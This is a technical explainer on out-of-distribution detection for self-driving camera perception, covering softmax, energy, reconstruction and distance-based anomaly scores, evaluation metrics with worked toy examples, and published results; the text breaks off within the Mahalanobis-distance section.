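# Out-of-distribution detection for camera-based driving perception: how the scores work and why they are hard to compare

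## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a driving system

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that resemble that data are called in-distribution (ID). In a driving system, the inputs are mostly camera images, and the models are neural networks that turn the images into a description of the street. An OOD detector runs alongside these networks. It scores how unfamiliar each image is, or each object or pixel within it, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit that the developer has set. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), a paper about image, text and speech classifiers in general.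 The idea is particularly relevant to driving because no set of recordings can capture everything that ends up on a road.

### An unfamiliar object with a familiar label

Lost cargo is the standard example. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) cites US traffic reports that attribute about 150 deaths a year to it. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), Lis, Honari and colleagues ran PSPNet, a segmentation network (one that assigns every pixel of an image to a class), on photographs of roads with odd items lying on them. The network had been trained on Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street scenes. It labelled the items as road, although a person sees them at once. A car plans its path inside the area that the network marks as drivable, so a planner relying on the camera alone would have treated the obstacles as drivable road.

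Besides labeling pixels, a camera system usually draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians and traces the lanes, and a planner turns all this into a path. The same unfamiliar object causes a different failure in each output. An object detector learns to draw boxes for a fixed list of categories, and *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024) points out that an obstacle outside those categories is treated as background and gets no box. A lane tracer can trace the lane correctly and still give no information about what is in it.

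The cause is in the last layer of the network. For each pixel, box or image, this layer computes one number per known class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers only divide that total among the known classes, although they look like probabilities. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that the network cannot class an object as none of the known categories and tends to be overconfident. Softmax uses the exponential function, so a modest lead in one logit becomes a score near 1. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

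A catch-all class may not detect unfamiliar objects reliably. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) tested a similar approach on simulated street scenes with foreign objects inserted. Their network already had a background class for whatever fitted no other class, and they used the probability of that class as the warning signal. This signal detected the foreign objects only a little better than guessing. They suspect that what a network learns as background does not match rare visual features.

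### What counts as out of distribution

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of distribution shift, and several later surveys build on its definitions. A covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of the images, while the set of classes stays the same. Fog, night or a dirty lens will cause one. A semantic shift also changes P(Y), the distribution of the labels, because the images include something that belongs to no training class, such as a sofa in the left lane.

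Yang and colleagues hold that, for most tasks, OOD detection should mean detecting semantic shift. A good classifier should cope with a change in appearance, so an alarm would interfere with its job. They make an exception for high-risk uses and also offer a looser definition, under which an input is OOD if the model cannot generalise to it or if its designers do not want it to. Driving does not fit either definition well. The same image of a snowy street may require no alarm for a network that segments it correctly, but urgently require one for a network that misses the pedestrians.

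*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) approaches OOD detection from safety engineering. It starts from the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions for which a developer argues that the car is safe. For a traffic-sign detector built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside this domain. A rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside the domain but outside what the network has learned. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the training images cover well, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. An image can therefore be within the operational design domain and still be OOD for the network, so every study has to state which distribution it means.

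OOD detection partly overlaps with two other notions, misclassification detection and the edge case. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define misclassification detection as the search for wrong predictions on ID data. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied it and OOD detection in the same paper, with the same score. The term "edge case" comes from vehicle testing. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, use it for a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention. A strange object far from the drivable area is an anomaly but not an edge case, because it poses no problem for the car. High speed, poor visibility and a sharp bend are each ordinary, but their combination may well be an edge case.

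Detectors also differ in what they score. A frame-level detector assigns one number to the whole image, which suits fog or nightfall. An object-level detector scores each bounding box, so an obstacle without a box gets no score. A pixel-level detector scores each pixel, producing a heat map. Hendrycks and colleagues favour the pixel level for driving. They argue that a street scene can be ordinary except in one patch, and that a car can respond more safely if it has the location of that patch.

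Some anomalies go undetected at all three levels. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, adopts a scale of corner cases in order of increasing detection difficulty: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. A scene may be unusual only in how many objects it contains, even though each object is familiar. One method in the survey therefore compares the count of each class in an image with the usual count.

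### Where the monitor sits and what an alarm sets off

Engineers call the component that computes the score a monitor. It runs in parallel with the perception network and takes in the camera image, the network's outputs, or its features, the vector of numbers that represents the image inside the network. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which use the perception model's own features, from wrappers, which put a second algorithm around the model. A filter needs little computation, but its quality depends on the model it checks. A wrapper avoids this dependence but needs more computation.

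Most studies address how to raise an alarm but not what should happen next, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), which lists possible responses. The system can switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect network, hand control back to a human driver, or brake hard. A car that relies on vision seldom has a simpler controller, so the usual options are the driver and the brakes, and emergency braking on a highway may itself be unsafe.

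Any robot has to choose an action at every moment, even after an alarm, so *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) calls for designing the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this for a drone whose fallback is to land, using model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead and keeps replanning. Landing immediately could put the drone in trees or on a road, so the controller changes the normal flight as little as it can while keeping a safe recovery within reach in case of an alarm.

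False alarms are therefore a serious problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a good runtime monitor should increase safety without decreasing availability, which means it should intervene only when necessary. A monitor that stops the car at every shadow increases safety but decreases availability. Mistakes matter less when engineers use the alarms to collect frames and add them to the training data later.

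### Confidence scores

The simplest monitor turns the logits the classifier already computes into a measure of confidence, so it needs no second network. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, one per class, softmax gives class k the probability pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a network has three classes, road, car and person, and computes the logits 5, 2 and 1 for one pixel. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The table lists four common scores computed from these numbers, with signs chosen so that a higher value means more unfamiliar, which reverses the sign used in some of the original papers. The last column repeats the calculation after subtracting 3 from every logit.

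| Score | Formula | Logits 5, 2, 1 | Logits 2, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max pₖ | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Maximum logit | −max zₖ | −5 | −2 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(zₖ) | −5.066 | −2.066 |

Maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's original baseline, uses only the probability of the top class. Entropy is computed from the whole distribution. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely, which for three classes gives ln 3, or about 1.10. In practice the two scores tend to agree. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which is closely related to entropy, and found its results highly correlated with those of maximum softmax probability.

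The last column shows the information that softmax discards. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the first two scores stay the same, while the maximum-logit and energy scores both rise by 3. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, base their argument on this difference. They show that, when the temperature T in their formula is 1, as it is here, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. In the example that is −5.066 + 5 = −0.066, the logarithm of 0.936. For familiar images the energy tends to be lower and the maximum logit higher, so the two terms partly cancel and the softmax score loses information. In their illustration, a classifier of small photographs gave an ID photograph a top probability of 1.0 and an OOD image of a house number 0.99, while the energies were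 −11.19 and −7.11.

The further claim that energy follows the probability density of the inputs calls for more caution. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all the logits of an image leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. A lower level on unfamiliar images would be a useful by-product of training, but whether it occurs has to be tested experimentally.

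Hendrycks and colleagues preferred the maximum logit for a more practical reason. When a network has hundreds of classes, many of them alike, the probability for an ordinary image spreads over several similar classes. This lowers the highest softmax probability and makes the image look unfamiliar. In a segmented street scene, the highest softmax probability also dips along the outline of every object, where one class gives way to the next, but the maximum logit can stay level.

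Bayesian variants of the confidence score run the same image through the network several times with some units switched off at random, and measure how much the outputs vary. Bogdoll and colleagues note that the repeated passes make these methods slow.

### From a score to an alarm, and how to grade it

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold. Developers rarely have a representative sample of the OOD inputs the system will meet, so Liu and colleagues set the threshold using only ID data, at a level that lets a large share of the ID images pass. The made-up list below shows ten frames, four of them OOD, with a threshold of 0.5.

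| Frame | Score | Truth | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | OOD | yes |
| 2 | 0.81 | ID | yes |
| 3 | 0.77 | OOD | yes |
| 4 | 0.70 | OOD | yes |
| 5 | 0.58 | ID | yes |
| 6 | 0.45 | ID | no |
| 7 | 0.40 | OOD | no |
| 8 | 0.33 | ID | no |
| 9 | 0.21 | ID | no |
| 10 | 0.12 | ID | no |

OOD is the positive class here. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of OOD frames that trigger an alarm, 3 of 4, or 0.75. The false alarm rate (FPR, for false positive rate) is the share of ID frames that trigger one, 2 of 6, or 0.33. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by OOD frames, 3 of 5, or 0.60. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. All four values depend on the threshold.

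AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random OOD frame scores higher than a random ID frame. The list has four OOD frames and six ID frames, which make 24 pairs. Frame 1 outscores all six ID frames, frames 3 and 4 outscore five each, and frame 7 outscores three. The OOD frame therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

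AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is commonly computed as average precision, the mean of the precision values at each OOD frame, going down the list from the top. Here those values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, and their mean is 0.75. A detector that guessed at random would score about 0.4, which is the prevalence, or the share of cases that are OOD. The prevalence is far lower on real roads, where obstacles typically cover less than 2% of the road surface, which is why Lis and colleagues make average precision their main metric.

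FPR95 is the error rate on one class when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other class correctly. Its value depends on which class is treated as positive. Hendrycks et al. and Lis et al. treat the anomalies as positive. They lower the threshold until it catches 95% of them, and then count false alarms. In the toy list, a threshold just under 0.40 catches all four OOD frames but also flags 3 of the 6 ID frames, giving an FPR95 of 0.50. Liu et al. treat the ID images as positive, so their threshold has to let 95% of the ID frames pass. For the same ten scores, this means passing all six ID frames, and 3 of the 4 OOD frames pass with them, giving an FPR95 of 0.75.

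Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier on images of typeset letters, and it gave its answers an average probability of 92%, even though the images showed no digits. The AUROC was still 0.85, because it depends only on how the scores rank, and real digits mostly received even higher probabilities. On small images with ten classes, Hendrycks and colleagues measured almost the same AUROC for the maximum logit (0.902) as for the softmax score (0.901). On a classifier with 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the mean AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. The gain was smaller on the pixels of their simulated streets, where AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.893 and the false alarm rate at 95% recall fell from 33.7% to 26.5%.

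Liu and colleagues reported that using the energy score instead of the softmax score reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 51% to 33%, averaged over six OOD datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and the softmax score had the higher AUROC on two of the six datasets. This is decent evidence for the energy score on small photographs, but it does not settle which score suits a driving camera.

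### The families of scores

Surveys group the remaining methods differently. Yang and colleagues have four groups, based on classification, density, distance and reconstruction. Bogdoll and colleagues, writing about driving, use five: confidence scores, reconstruction, generative models, feature extraction, and prediction of the next frames. Lu and colleagues sort methods by the access they require, since a company that buys its perception network may be unable to retrain it. They put large pretrained models in a separate class. For someone building a monitor, the most useful division is by the inputs a method uses.

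| Family | What raises the score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Logits without a clear winner, or low logits overall | The classifier's output |
| Reconstruction | A large difference between the image and a rebuilt copy, for instance from an autoencoder | Training images only |
| Density and distance | Features that are improbable under a model of the training features, such as a Gaussian, or far from them | Features of the training images |
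| Language-guided | A poor match with descriptions of the familiar, or a good match with descriptions of the unfamiliar | Sentences or class names, and a model that can compare them with images |

The language-guided family mainly uses CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in one feature space so that software can measure their similarity. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that CLIP's training data were so vast that being unlike them is no longer a helpful criterion for OOD. With CLIP, an image is instead OOD when it belongs to none of the classes that the user has named in text. The user can therefore change what counts as OOD by editing the list of classes, with few or no training images.

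Several of these families can also train on examples of outliers, which researchers call outlier exposure. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier to give high energy to a large collection of miscellaneous web images, the share of OOD images it wrongly accepted fell from 33% to 3%. Yang and colleagues warn, importantly for driving, that performance depends heavily on how closely the collected outliers are related to those the system later encounters.

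## Reconstruction scores

A reconstruction score measures the difference between an image and a copy rebuilt by a neural network. In its simplest form, a developer trains the network to compress and rebuild images of normal driving, without labels or examples of outliers. The premise is that the network rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference is a sign of unfamiliar content.

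### Autoencoders and the pixel error

The usual network for this is an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder f turns an image x into a much shorter list of numbers, z = f(x), called the code or latent vector. The decoder g turns the code back into an image x′ = g(z) of the original size. Training adjusts both to bring x′ as close to x as possible. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as grey road at the bottom of the frame and sky at the top. The network should therefore distort a frame that lacks these regularities.

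The standard measure of the distortion is the mean squared error:

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

W and H are the width and height of the image, C is the number of colour channels (usually three), and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and each one is off by 0.2, the error is 0.04.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces each number in the code with a bell curve, described by a mean and a spread. During training, it draws a code at random from these curves and decodes it. An extra term in the training loss keeps the curves close to a standard normal distribution. Nearby codes therefore tend to decode to similar images, and the codes of normal frames fill a compact region. The score can still be the pixel error.

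### SelfOracle's threshold

To interpret a reconstruction error of 0.05, a developer needs to know what errors normal driving produces. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor that derives its threshold from those errors. SelfOracle runs beside a network that steers a simulated car and is meant to raise an alarm a few seconds before the car crashes or leaves the road.

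SelfOracle first trains an autoencoder on frames from normal driving and records the error on each frame. It then fits a Gamma distribution to the errors. This is a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail, and its density is f(e) = βᵅ eᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βe) / Γ(α). The parameter α sets the shape, and β, the rate, sets the scale. The developer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is the error that only a share ε of normal frames should exceed:

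θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Here F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the curve below a given error.

In the published example, which uses a VAE, the fit gives α = 15 and β = 392. The mean error is then α/β, or 0.038, and the standard deviation is √α/β, or 0.010. Inverting F gives these thresholds:

| Accepted false alarm rate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
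| 0.1% | 0.076 |

A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 1% threshold at 0.061. Because the Gamma curve has a long tail, about 2% of it lies above that point, so using the normal threshold would produce about twice as many false alarms as intended.

Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma curve by treating the pixel errors as independent and normally distributed, since the sum of the squares of such errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution. Independence is doubtful because their fitted shape of 15 corresponds to only about 30 independent errors of equal variance, while a frame has thousands of pixels. Errors in different pixels probably rise and fall together. The better argument for the curve is that it matches the histogram of errors and that, in simulated normal driving, the VAE's false alarm rate was 4.6% when the chosen rate was 5%.

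In the last step, SelfOracle compares the threshold with the average error over the most recent k frames, which makes a single bad frame less likely to trigger an alarm. Suppose that five successive frames have errors of 0.040, 0.038, 0.090, 0.041 and 0.039, perhaps because of a flash of glare in the third. The third error exceeds the 1% threshold, but the average is 0.050 and triggers no alarm. Averaging also delays the alarm when conditions have really changed.

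*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) keeps the Gamma threshold and adds graded responses. At reconstruction errors from 0.05 to 0.059, the system waits to see whether the anomaly passes and warns the driver if it doesn't. From 0.059 it also slows the car, and from 0.069 it brakes and hands over control. These limits reflect the errors at which the simulated car drifted or crashed, so a different camera or autoencoder would need new ones.

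### Small objects and unfamiliar textures

Fog or nightfall changes nearly every pixel, so it can raise the average error of a whole frame. A small obstacle has far less effect. In the fit above, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical frame has an error of 0.038. If a box covers 1% of such a frame and the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, with an average squared error of 0.5 across its pixels, the frame's error rises only to 0.043. The box would have to cover almost 6% of the frame to reach the 1% threshold. The experiments with SelfOracle and DeepGuard don't test small obstacles, because their anomalies were rain, fog, snow and darkness.

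One remedy is to score small patches separately. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), a survey of pixel-level methods for driving, traces this idea to Creusot and Munawar (2015), who rebuild patches of road surface with a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of shallow network. The network should rebuild a patch that contains an obstacle as plain road. According to the survey, the rebuilt images are of low quality, and working in patches makes the method less effective on larger objects.

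In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) re-implemented the patch method with 8-by-8-pixel patches and trained it on empty road from Cityscapes. It did much better when they scored only the road area instead of the whole image. It did much worse on photographs from other places because the road textures differed from those in Cityscapes, and unfamiliar but harmless asphalt also produces a large error.

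Even among familiar images, the reconstruction error depends on how complicated the image is. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained each autoencoder on a single handwritten digit and treated the other nine as OOD. The reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.999 when the familiar digit was 1, but only 0.778 when it was 8. This is probably because a 1 is a single stroke, which almost any of the networks can rebuild, while an 8 is difficult even for a network trained on eights. Detection may similarly be harder on a street full of foliage and railings than on an empty motorway.

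### Rebuilding the scene from its labels

Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to return a lower-quality copy of the whole image, regardless of what it shows. In their alternative, called resynthesis, a second network, the generator, rebuilds the street scene using only the segmentation network's label map. If the segmentation network has mistaken a box for road, the new image shows road where the box was.

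The generator is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to make realistic images by training against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the images must also match a given input, here the label map.

Resynthesis can locate an object such as a box for two reasons. First, the label map cannot record the box's appearance, whereas an autoencoder's code can carry enough of it to produce a blurred copy. Second, the method keeps one score per pixel, so a large difference at the box is not averaged out over the frame.

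Subtracting one image from the other would still fail, because the labels don't record colour and a red car may be regenerated in blue. Lis and colleagues therefore train a discrepancy network to pick out the differences that matter. It takes the label map and both images as input, and compares the images using features from VGG, a standard image classifier. They create training examples by taking correctly labelled street scenes, giving some objects a wrong class at random, and generating images from the altered maps. The network learns to find the altered objects, so its training requires no examples of unknown objects.

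The method was tested on Lost and Found, a set of photographs of small items left on streets, and on 60 photographs of animals, rocks and other objects on or near roads. It beat the patch method and two methods based on variation among repeated predictions. On Lost and Found, its AUROC was 0.82 over the whole image and 0.93 within the road area. The score was higher within the road area partly because an obstacle is easier to detect against bare road than against a whole street.

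Resynthesis works reliably only when the segmentation network gives the whole of an unknown object one wrong label. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways the network can mislabel such an object. It may assign one wrong class, such as labelling a bird as a person. It may merge the object with the background, such as labelling a box as street. Or it may break the object into fragments, such as labelling a dog as part person, part vegetation and part terrain. Resynthesis can handle the first two cases, but the generator renders fragmented labels poorly, which makes the comparison unreliable. Confidence scores do respond to fragments, but they often miss a confident mistake.

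Their method, SynBoost, therefore combines the two. For each pixel it computes the softmax entropy, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and a perceptual difference (the difference between the VGG features of the original and generated images). These maps are inputs to the comparison network and also contribute to the final score through a weighted average. SynBoost also trains on objects in Cityscapes that belong to no labelled class, treating them as anomalies.

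The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time, on real photographs from Fishyscapes, a benchmark for unknown objects in street scenes. For FPR95, the anomalous pixels are the positive class.

| Version | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier resynthesis method, with updated networks | 6% | 48% |
| New comparison network | 15% | 63% |
| With unlabelled objects in training | 39% | 64% |
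| With the uncertainty maps as input | 58% | 66% |
| With the maps also averaged into the score | 55% | 40% |

The figures are means over five training runs, and some results vary by 10 points or more between runs. The additions still clearly helped, but much of the gain has little to do with reconstruction. Training on unlabelled objects is a form of outlier exposure, and Di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that it loses the advantage of not needing OOD data. SynBoost still fails on objects that cover only a few pixels or blend into the background.

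Speed is another obstacle. SynBoost took about 1.5 seconds per image on a 2017 graphics card, although 1.26 seconds of this went to the segmentation network, which a car would have to run anyway. A version with lighter networks took 0.175 seconds, but average precision fell from 55% to 36%.

Zhao and colleagues describe JSR-Net, which simplifies the rebuilding step by replacing the GAN with a small decoder that rebuilds only the road. The decoder is trained to copy the road well and anomalies badly. JSR-Net needs less computation but raises false alarms on thin structures. Its successor, DaCUP, reduces false alarms with an inpainting step, which fills in parts of the image from their surroundings, but this makes the system more complex. Zhao and colleagues report that interest in reconstruction methods has since declined. In their comparison on the obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the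 best reconstruction method, DaCUP, had an FPR95 of 1.13%, compared with 0.02% for the best method overall.

### Diffusion models

GANs were also used in place of the autoencoder. One early method trained a GAN on normal images and then searched for the code whose generated image came closest to the input. Lis and colleagues object that the search takes a lot of computation and does not locate the anomaly. According to *RDDPM* (2025), a paper on anomaly segmentation outside driving, later versions use an encoder to find the code directly.

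Much of the recent work uses diffusion models instead. A diffusion model learns from images with varying amounts of random noise. At noise level t, the noisy image is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. The network learns to predict ε, and by removing the predicted noise step by step it can turn pure noise into a new image.

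To detect anomalies, the model has to produce a normal version of the scene in the input. A common method adds a limited amount of noise to the input and then removes it, which preserves the layout. The amount is difficult to choose because too little noise leaves the anomaly in place and too much erases the rest of the scene as well. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one way to choose it, which is to add more noise when the input's features are further from those of normal images.

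In *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025) steer the process instead. They look for an edited image that is probable under the training data and close to the input by sampling from q(x) · exp(−λ‖x − x_input‖²), where q is the distribution of training images and λ sets the weight of closeness. At each step, the model estimates the final clean image, and the method moves this estimate slightly towards the input. They trained the model on off-road scenes without vehicles, buildings or people. Given a picture with a vehicle in it, the model blends the vehicle into the dirt behind it, and the method then identifies the parts of the image that changed.

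This takes about 18 seconds per image, or 1.8 seconds with a faster sampling method, which is far too slow for a moving car. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* avoids the delay by computing the anomaly map in one pass of the diffusion model, without rebuilding the image. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes reconstruction methods as effective but says they need a lot of computation and are less suitable for real-time use.

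All these models also assume that the training images are free of anomalies. *RDDPM* offers a version that tolerates some anomalies in the training data. Its experiments do not involve driving, but the problem is relevant there because hours of street video are likely to contain a few odd objects that nobody removed.

### Anomalies that come back intact

A more basic problem is that an autoencoder can rebuild unfamiliar images very well. When Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder on zeros, it rebuilt some other digits more accurately than at least 48% of the test zeros. Any threshold that flagged those digits would also flag those zeros.

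A longer code can make this worse, because the network may learn to copy any input. For an autoencoder trained on twos, AUROC fell from 0.900 with 4 numbers in the code to 0.652 with 798. But a short code does not solve the problem. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder rebuilds some points perfectly no matter how far they are from the training data. Suppose all the training points lie on the diagonal of a graph, between (0, 0) and (1, 1). One number is enough to encode a position on the diagonal, so the autoencoder learns to project every point onto that line. It rebuilds (100, 100) with no error. The point (1, 0) is much closer to the training data but comes back as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.25. The score therefore measures a point's distance from the line rather than from the training data.

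Practical autoencoders are not linear, but many use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Far enough beyond the training data, the units can stop switching between these two states, and the network then behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes also found the problem in an image autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They decoded a point away from the training codes, and the resulting image resembled none of the three digits. The autoencoder rebuilt this image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47.

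This proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common, because Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately. Whether the effect appeared depended on the choice of digits, the random starting values and even the stage of training. They did not count how often it occurs with real obstacles on roads. The instability is still worrying in a safety monitor, because a developer with only normal images cannot tell whether a particular autoencoder has the flaw. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such images before relying on the score.

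Denouden and colleagues address this by adding the reconstruction error to the Mahalanobis distance between the image's code and the average training code. This distance takes the spread of the training codes into account. They scale the two terms so that neither dominates. In the example above, (100, 100) would get a high score. The combined score raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5.

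Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances between codes are always reliable. They trained an autoencoder on images of zeros and ones, and found an artificial image that the network rebuilt well even though the image's code lay between those of the two digits. The average training code can lie in the same gap, so a score based on distance from that average might miss the image. Denouden and colleagues avoided this problem by training on one digit at a time, but street scenes come in many kinds. According to Bouman and Heskes, another remedy, a memory module that limits what the decoder can produce, makes the network much worse at rebuilding normal images.

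The remaining remedy is to compare features instead of pixels, as SynBoost does with its perceptual difference. Jiang and colleagues tested this directly by trying several comparisons with the same diffusion method on two off-road datasets. Comparing pixel colours gave an AUPR of 0.302 on one dataset and 0.144 on the other. The diffusion model slightly alters the whole image, and a pixel comparison picks up all of these changes. Comparing features from a version of CLIP raised the figures to 0.709 and 0.568.

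They also ran a baseline with no diffusion model or reconstruction. It measured how far each of the input's CLIP features, the same kind used in the full method, was from the nearest feature in the training images. This scored 0.705 and 0.536, almost as high as the full method, so most of the improvement over pixel colours seems to come from the features and very little from the reconstruction.

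## Density and distance scores

The baseline that nearly matched the diffusion method of Jiang and colleagues simply compared an image's features with those of the training images. Density and distance scores all build on this idea. A developer models where the training images lie, usually in feature space, and the monitor scores a new image by how improbable it is under that model or how far it is from the training images. This requires no examples of outliers.

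In most of the methods, a fixed network turns each of the n training images into a feature vector of D numbers, f₁ to fₙ. The developer then fits a description of these vectors, such as their mean or a probability density. At run time, the same network turns the new image into a vector f*, and the monitor compares f* with the description.

The network can be the perception network itself or a separate vision foundation model, such as CLIP or DINOv2. Vision foundation models are large image networks trained on broad data and reused for other tasks. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model, so its monitor works without access to the perception network. Most of the formulas below follow that paper, with the sign reversed where its version gives familiar images the higher value.

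### Distance from the training features

The cheapest score compares the direction of the new vector with that of the mean training vector f̄:

s(x*) = 1 − (f* · f̄) / (‖f*‖ ‖f̄‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The lengths of the vectors do not affect it.

A mean summarizes features well only when they form a single cluster. Suppose daytime images have features near (1, 0) and night images near (0, 1), in equal numbers, so the mean is (0.5, 0.5). If the score is the cosine distance from the mean, an ordinary daytime image scores 0.29, while a strange image with features (0.7, 0.7), which resembles nothing in the training set, scores 0.

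Keser and colleagues also average the cosine similarity over all n training vectors, which takes n comparisons instead of one. This does not solve the problem, because if every training vector has length one, the average ranks images exactly as the cosine similarity with their mean does.

The nearest-neighbour score keeps all the training vectors and uses the distance to the k-th closest of them, f₍ₖ₎:

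s(x*) = ‖f* − f₍ₖ₎‖

In the example, the strange image is 0.76 from both clusters and a daytime image is close to 0 from its own cluster, so the score now correctly ranks the strange image as more unusual. With k = 1, a single odd training image can make similar images look familiar. A larger k requires several such images.

Euclidean distance counts a step in any direction of feature space equally, even though the training features may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

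d(f*)² = (f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f* − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

A simple example has two features, the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. For sky brightness a and road brightness b, the formula becomes d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36. Image A shows a very bright sky and road, while Image B shows a fairly bright sky above a fairly dark road.

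| Image | Features | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.16 |

Image A is more unusual than image B by Euclidean distance, but less unusual by Mahalanobis distance. If the training features follow a Gaussian distribution, about 11% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, but only 0.7% have a larger one than B.

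*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), a paper on text models, expresses the squared distance as a sum over D directions, each with its own weight. In the example, the training data have a standard deviation of 1.342 along the diagonal where both features rise together, and 0.447 across it. A lies 2.83 along the diagonal, which is 2.83 / 1.342 = 2.11 standard deviations. B lies 1.414 across it, which is 1.414 / 0.447 = 3.16 standard deviations.

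The directions with the least variation count most and are also the hardest to estimate. With 1,024 features, the covariance matrix Σ has 524,800 distinct entries, while the Cityscapes training set has 2,975 images. If there are fewer images than features, Σ has no inverse, and the developer has to simplify or adjust it.

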